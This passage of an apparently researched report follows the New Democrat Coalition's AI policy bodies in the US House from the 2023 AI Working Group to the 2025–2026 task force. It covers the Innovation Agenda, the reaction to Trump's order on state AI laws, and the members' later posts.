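| Derek Kilmer | Led | Co-led | Briefing statement; endorsed bill; statement on the ten bills |
| Haley Stevens | Signed | Co-led | Endorsed bill; led the NIST visit |
| Sara Jacobs | Signed | Signed | Endorsed bill; joined the NIST visit |
| Don Beyer | Signed | Signed | Endorsed bill |
| Susie Lee | Signed | Signed | Briefing statement |
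| Jeff Jackson | Signed | Did not sign | None found |

Jackson's contribution is the hardest of the six to judge. He sponsored none of the endorsed bills and was the only leader who did not sign both letters. He may have done more in the group's private meetings.

The group's monthly meetings with experts were probably a large part of its work. They covered disinformation, AI governance, workforce impacts, consumer safety and data privacy. Several of these subjects reappear in the letters and bills, so the meetings may have influenced what the group supported. But the coalition seldom named the speakers and did not connect any meeting to a letter or bill.

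The coalition also does not appear to have published a final report from the group. Its Innovation Agenda came out in 2025, after the group had ended, so the ten endorsements are the fullest public statement of what the group wanted Congress to do.

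## From working group to task force in the 119th Congress, 2025 to 2026

The AI Working Group ended with the 118th Congress in January 2025. On February 26, the coalition announced its policy bodies for the new Congress and assigned AI to a task force chaired by Valerie Foushee, who had been an ordinary member of the old group. The task force is part of a larger Innovation and Technology Working Group, chaired by Sam Liccardo, whose California district is in Silicon Valley. None of the AI Working Group's six leaders received an AI post in the new arrangement.

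### The new chart

The New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Lay Out Vision & Policy Platform for 119th Congress* (2025) lists nine working groups containing 25 "initial" task forces. Each working group covers a broad area, and its task forces study narrower topics and develop recommendations and legislative frameworks.

In 2023, the coalition's task forces were its main policy bodies, and the AI Working Group ranked beside them. By the 119th Congress, working groups were the main bodies and task forces ranked below them. The change from "AI Working Group" to "AI Task Force" therefore moved AI down a level as well as changing the group's name.

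| Main body in 2023 | Chair in 2023 | Closest match in 2025 | Level in 2025 | Chair in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change and Clean Energy | Scott Peters | Environment, Climate, and Clean Energy | Working group | Scott Peters |
| Health Care, Substance Use, and Mental Health | Terri Sewell | Health Care | Working group | Terri Sewell |
| Immigration and Border Security | Greg Stanton | Immigration and Border Security | Working group | Greg Stanton |
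| Affordable Housing | Norma Torres | Housing, Infrastructure, and Transportation | Working group | Norma Torres |
| Economic Growth and Fiscal Responsibility | Chrissy Houlahan | Economic Growth and Cost of Living | Working group | Chrissy Houlahan |
| Workforce Development | Kathy Manning | Workforce and Education | Working group | Gabe Vasquez |
| National Security | Marilyn Strickland | National Security | Working group | Gil Cisneros |
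| Trade | Lizzie Fletcher | Trade and Tariffs | Task force | Don Beyer |
| Farm Bill | Kim Schrier | Farm Bill | Task force | Jim Costa |
| Artificial Intelligence | Derek Kilmer | Artificial Intelligence | Task force | Valerie Foushee |

Seven of the ten subjects kept their own main body, and five of those bodies kept their chairs. Trade, the farm bill and AI each became part of a body that covered a broader subject.

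The coalition probably cared no less about AI after the move. In early 2023 it had no main body for technology, and Liccardo's group became one, much like the Technology Task Force of 2019. The group has only two task forces, Foushee's on AI and one on digital assets such as cryptocurrency, so AI makes up a large share of its work.

The coalition published a full membership list for the AI working group in 2023. Its 2025 chart names only Foushee for the task force, and its page for the working group lists only chairs. Without a roster, it is impossible to tell how large the task force is or how many of the original 23 members joined it. The chart leaves out full membership lists for all 34 bodies, so the omission is not specific to AI.

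### Where the 2023 members went

Four of the 23 left the House when the 118th Congress ended. Kilmer chose not to run again, Jackson was elected North Carolina's attorney general, Slotkin won a Senate seat in Michigan, and Caraveo lost her Colorado seat to a Republican. The group thus lost its chair and one of its vice chairs.

Of the 19 who remained, seven took posts in the coalition and at least two others held posts in the wider House Democratic leadership.

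| Member | Role in the 2023 AI group | Post in the 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee | Member | Chair, AI Task Force |
| Brittany Pettersen | Member | Chair, Digital Assets Task Force |
| Nikki Budzinski | Member | Coalition vice chair for policy |
| Don Beyer | Vice chair | Chair, Trade and Tariffs Task Force |
| Steven Horsford | Member | Chair, Taxes Task Force |
| Chrissy Houlahan | Member | Chair, Economic Growth and Cost of Living Working Group |
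| Kim Schrier | Member | Chair, Rural Revitalization Working Group |
| Susie Lee | Vice chair | Battleground leadership representative, House Democrats |
| Lori Trahan | Member | Co-chair, Democratic Policy and Communications Committee |

Budzinski took over Kilmer's policy post but not his role as AI chair. The New Democrat Coalition (2024) announced her election in November 2024, along with that of a new coalition chair, Brad Schneider of Illinois. She led none of the bodies on the 2025 chart. Of the four vice chairs elected in November, only Salud Carbajal led one of these bodies, on farm labor. Kilmer's double role therefore looks like a personal choice rather than part of the policy job.

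The coalition did not explain why it picked Foushee. She had signed both of the old group's letters, served on the bipartisan House AI task force and held a senior seat on the Science Committee. Pettersen had also served on the bipartisan task force, and her bill on AI-driven financial scams was among the ten the group endorsed in 2024. Beyer had the strongest technical background of anyone on the 2023 list, but he had also been a vice chair of the Trade Task Force and led its successor in 2025.

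According to the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Congratulate House Democratic Leadership Following Caucus Elections*, Lee's post made her the leadership voice for Democrats from competitive districts. Roll Call (2024) described Trahan's committee as the House Democrats' messaging arm. Neither job has much to do with AI, though Trahan returned to the subject in 2026.

Haley Stevens, the most visible of the old vice chairs, has no post on the 2025 chart, and neither does Sara Jacobs, though either could have worked with Foushee's task force without a title.

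### The Innovation Agenda

On July 24, 2025, Liccardo, Foushee and Pettersen released the Innovation Agenda, a seven-page list of positions that the coalition wanted Congress and the Trump administration to adopt. *New Dems Release Innovation Agenda to Unleash American Potential* (2025), a release from Foushee's office, lists the agenda's seven priorities. AI leadership is fourth, and the others include research funding, trade, the workforce and online privacy. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) nevertheless called the whole document an AI platform, perhaps because President Trump had just released his own AI action plan.

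The New Democrat Coalition favored light regulation of AI. It opposed licensing and registration mandates and strict rules on how companies develop models. It said Congress should define the outcomes it wants to prevent, support standards for transparency and testing, and add rules gradually as it learns. It also said penalties should fall on people who misuse AI for fraud, deception or invasions of privacy, not on the underlying tools.

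As its one exception, the coalition would consider rules on development itself, case by case, for models that "may inherently pose some form of threat". Its only example was artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The agenda is vaguest about these systems, although the coalition regarded them as potentially the most dangerous. It does not define the term, or say who would decide that a model qualified or what rules would then apply.

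Most of the other AI proposals involve money or voluntary cooperation:

- The government would encourage investment in safety and security, and in research on making AI systems easier to explain. Universities would do some of this work, along with "non-regulatory" bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the standards agency that the old group visited in 2024.
- Developers would work with the government on shared tests, and could try out their systems before release without penalty.
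- Universities, especially public ones, would get better access to computing power and data.
- New rules should not add to the advantages that the largest AI companies have over smaller rivals.
- Developers would have to design AI for medicine, lending and education so that it reduces existing disparities.

Several of these ideas continue the old group's work. The proposal on university computing has the same aim as the CREATE AI Act, and the agenda's support for teaching AI in schools resembles the AI Literacy Act. The agenda also addresses the coalition's older concern about displaced workers, with tax credits for employers that help community colleges design retraining courses and commit to hire the graduates.

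The agenda does not mention deepfakes or election content, though Kilmer's main concern had been deceptive AI content in elections, on which he led a letter and sponsored a bill. His bill would still fit the agenda's general approach, since it would have punished a harmful use of AI without restricting the tools themselves. The agenda also omits Beyer's 2023 proposal for a new federal AI regulator, which fits that approach less well.

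Liccardo also made a political case. Axios reported that the coalition recognized Democrats had lost valuable allies in Silicon Valley, and Liccardo told the outlet that Trump's was "the most anti-innovation administration in American history", citing its policies on immigration, tariffs and research. The coalition's own immigration proposals, such as a visa for startup founders, were partly an answer to this, and they take up more of the agenda than a reader would expect from an "AI platform".

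The coalition marked the document "Version 1", attached no bills, and said it would refine the ideas with other Democrats and with Republicans. The agenda is much more specific than the "regulatory framework" the coalition promised in August 2023, but it is still a statement of principles that Congress could not vote on.

### Foushee on state AI laws

The Innovation Agenda called for "uniform federal standards" on privacy and consumer safety but left open what should happen to state AI laws, especially while Congress had not passed a national law.

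In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Rep. Valerie Foushee responded on December 12 in a statement from her office, *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration’s Unconstitutional Executive Order* (2025). She called the order an overreach that "tramples over states' rights" and objected to its threat to withhold billions of dollars in broadband funds from states that did not comply. She also said that Republicans had stalled on AI protections and now wanted to remove the states' protections without a serious national strategy.

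Foushee's statement is compatible with the agenda, because one can want a single national standard and still object to removing state rules before it exists. She ended by inviting Republicans to work on a federal framework, but neither she nor the coalition said whether it should override stricter state laws. That question is harder, because a uniform standard would seem to require overriding at least some of them.

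Foushee issued the statement as chair of the AI Task Force, the clearest example of her using that title on her own. The Innovation Agenda had come out under the name of Liccardo's working group, whereas in the previous Congress the AI group had sent letters and endorsed bills under its own name.

### The House Democratic commission

On December 9, three days before Foushee's statement, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Foushee, Ted Lieu of California and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone were also co-chairs because they were the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees. The commission would meet throughout 2026.

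The commission has a wider reach than the coalition's task force. All House Democrats could take part, and Jeffries wanted it to work with the committees that handle AI bills to build expertise. The announcement from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), also promised "key roles" to Democrats who had served on the bipartisan House AI task force. Five people from the coalition's 2023 list had served on that task force, and all five were still in the House.

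Jeffries said the commission was needed because Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force. The task force had finished its report a year earlier, so he presumably meant that Republicans had not revived it.

Foushee sounded firmer in this role than the Innovation Agenda had. She promised "clear, enforceable rules of the road" to protect privacy, civil rights and jobs, whereas the coalition had stressed gradual regulation and voluntary testing. The difference may be mostly in emphasis, since the coalition also wanted enforceable privacy and consumer protections.

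In June 2026, the commission's position put two members of the 2023 AI group on opposite sides. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the bipartisan task force, had written a discussion draft, a proposed bill that members circulate for comment before introducing it. On June 4, Foushee, Lieu and Gottheimer rejected it in a statement from Lieu's office, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). They thanked the two sponsors for a bipartisan effort but said that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the organizations the commission had consulted did not consider it a basis for productive dialogue.

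That wording suggests that the co-chairs found the draft too weak, but they did not name any provision they opposed. They were also speaking for the commission, not the New Democrats, so the statement does not show which side most of the coalition would have taken. Still, it shows that the 2023 members had not agreed on an approach to AI legislation.

### The 2026 governing agenda

The New Democrat Coalition's latest plans for AI are in *New Dems' American Promise*, a governing agenda that combines ten earlier policy platforms with a new one on corruption. In its May 15 newsletter, the New Democrat Coalition (2026) called it its flagship agenda and said it was unveiled that Tuesday. Leaders meant it to guide their work "through the rest of the 119th Congress and beyond", according to the coalition's *New Dems Release Governing Agenda*.

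In the summary, the coalition promised to "harness the potential of AI while establishing guardrails that protect workers and consumers". The detailed AI section repeats the 2025 Innovation Agenda word for word, including the opposition to licensing and the undefined exception for artificial general intelligence. The coalition had not revised its "Version 1" despite ten months of debate, Trump's order on state laws and the creation of the Democratic commission.

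The 2026 version has a new introduction, which opens with the Trump administration's cuts to science. The 2025 version opened with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and a comparison to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The new introduction also describes a visit to Menlo Park in Liccardo's district, where technology companies told coalition members what infrastructure, energy, housing and worker training the industry would need. The coalition credits Liccardo's working group with the Innovation Agenda and does not mention Foushee in that section, although it names task force chairs in the sections on energy and veterans.

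The coalition's most concrete new promise related to AI is to make data centers pay for their own energy, which it listed under lowering costs. In 2025 it had proposed speeding up data center construction through faster permits for expanding the electric grid and tax incentives for using sustainable energy. Those proposals remain in the 2026 text, so the coalition now supports building data centers quickly as long as other customers do not pay for their power.

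### Leadership in late 2026

Liccardo, Foushee and Pettersen were still listed in their posts in June 2026. They probably still hold them in December, since the coalition kept its previous AI leaders until the end of the last Congress. The New Democrat Coalition's *Members* page shows that Schneider and Budzinski also remained chair and vice chair for policy in late November.

Budzinski will succeed Schneider as coalition chair in the Congress that opens in January 2027. She was the first to enter the race, in September, according to Gonzalez's *Rep. Nikki Budzinski Announces a Bid to Chair the New Democrat Coalition* (NOTUS, 2026). Gonzalez expected that the next chair would have to manage conflicts with a new group of left-wing Democrats. The coalition elected Budzinski in November, and she will lead 142 members, 40 of them new, according to *Budzinski elected chair of House Democratic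 coalition* (St. Louis American, 2026).

Her election puts a member of the 2023 AI group in charge of the coalition, but it is weak evidence about her plans for AI. She signed neither of the group's letters, and her work as vice chair for policy covered every subject.

The larger change is that the coalition will have more power to advance its proposals. KSL's *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority* (2026) reported that Democrats take control of the House in January. According to the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Welcome 40 New Members, Coalition Grows to Record 142 Members* (2026), coalition members will make up more than half of the incoming House Democrats. The old AI group needed Republican leaders to bring its bills to a vote, whereas its successor will need Democratic leaders, who depend on New Democrat votes. Any bill must still pass the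 Senate and either get Trump's signature or survive a veto.

The old group's membership will also shrink again. Jeremy Moss, one of the 40 new members, will take over Stevens's district in Michigan. That leaves Beyer, Jacobs and Lee as the only leaders of the 2023 group who could still be in the House. The coalition announced its policy bodies in March 2023 and late February 2025, so it may not name its next AI chair until early 2027.
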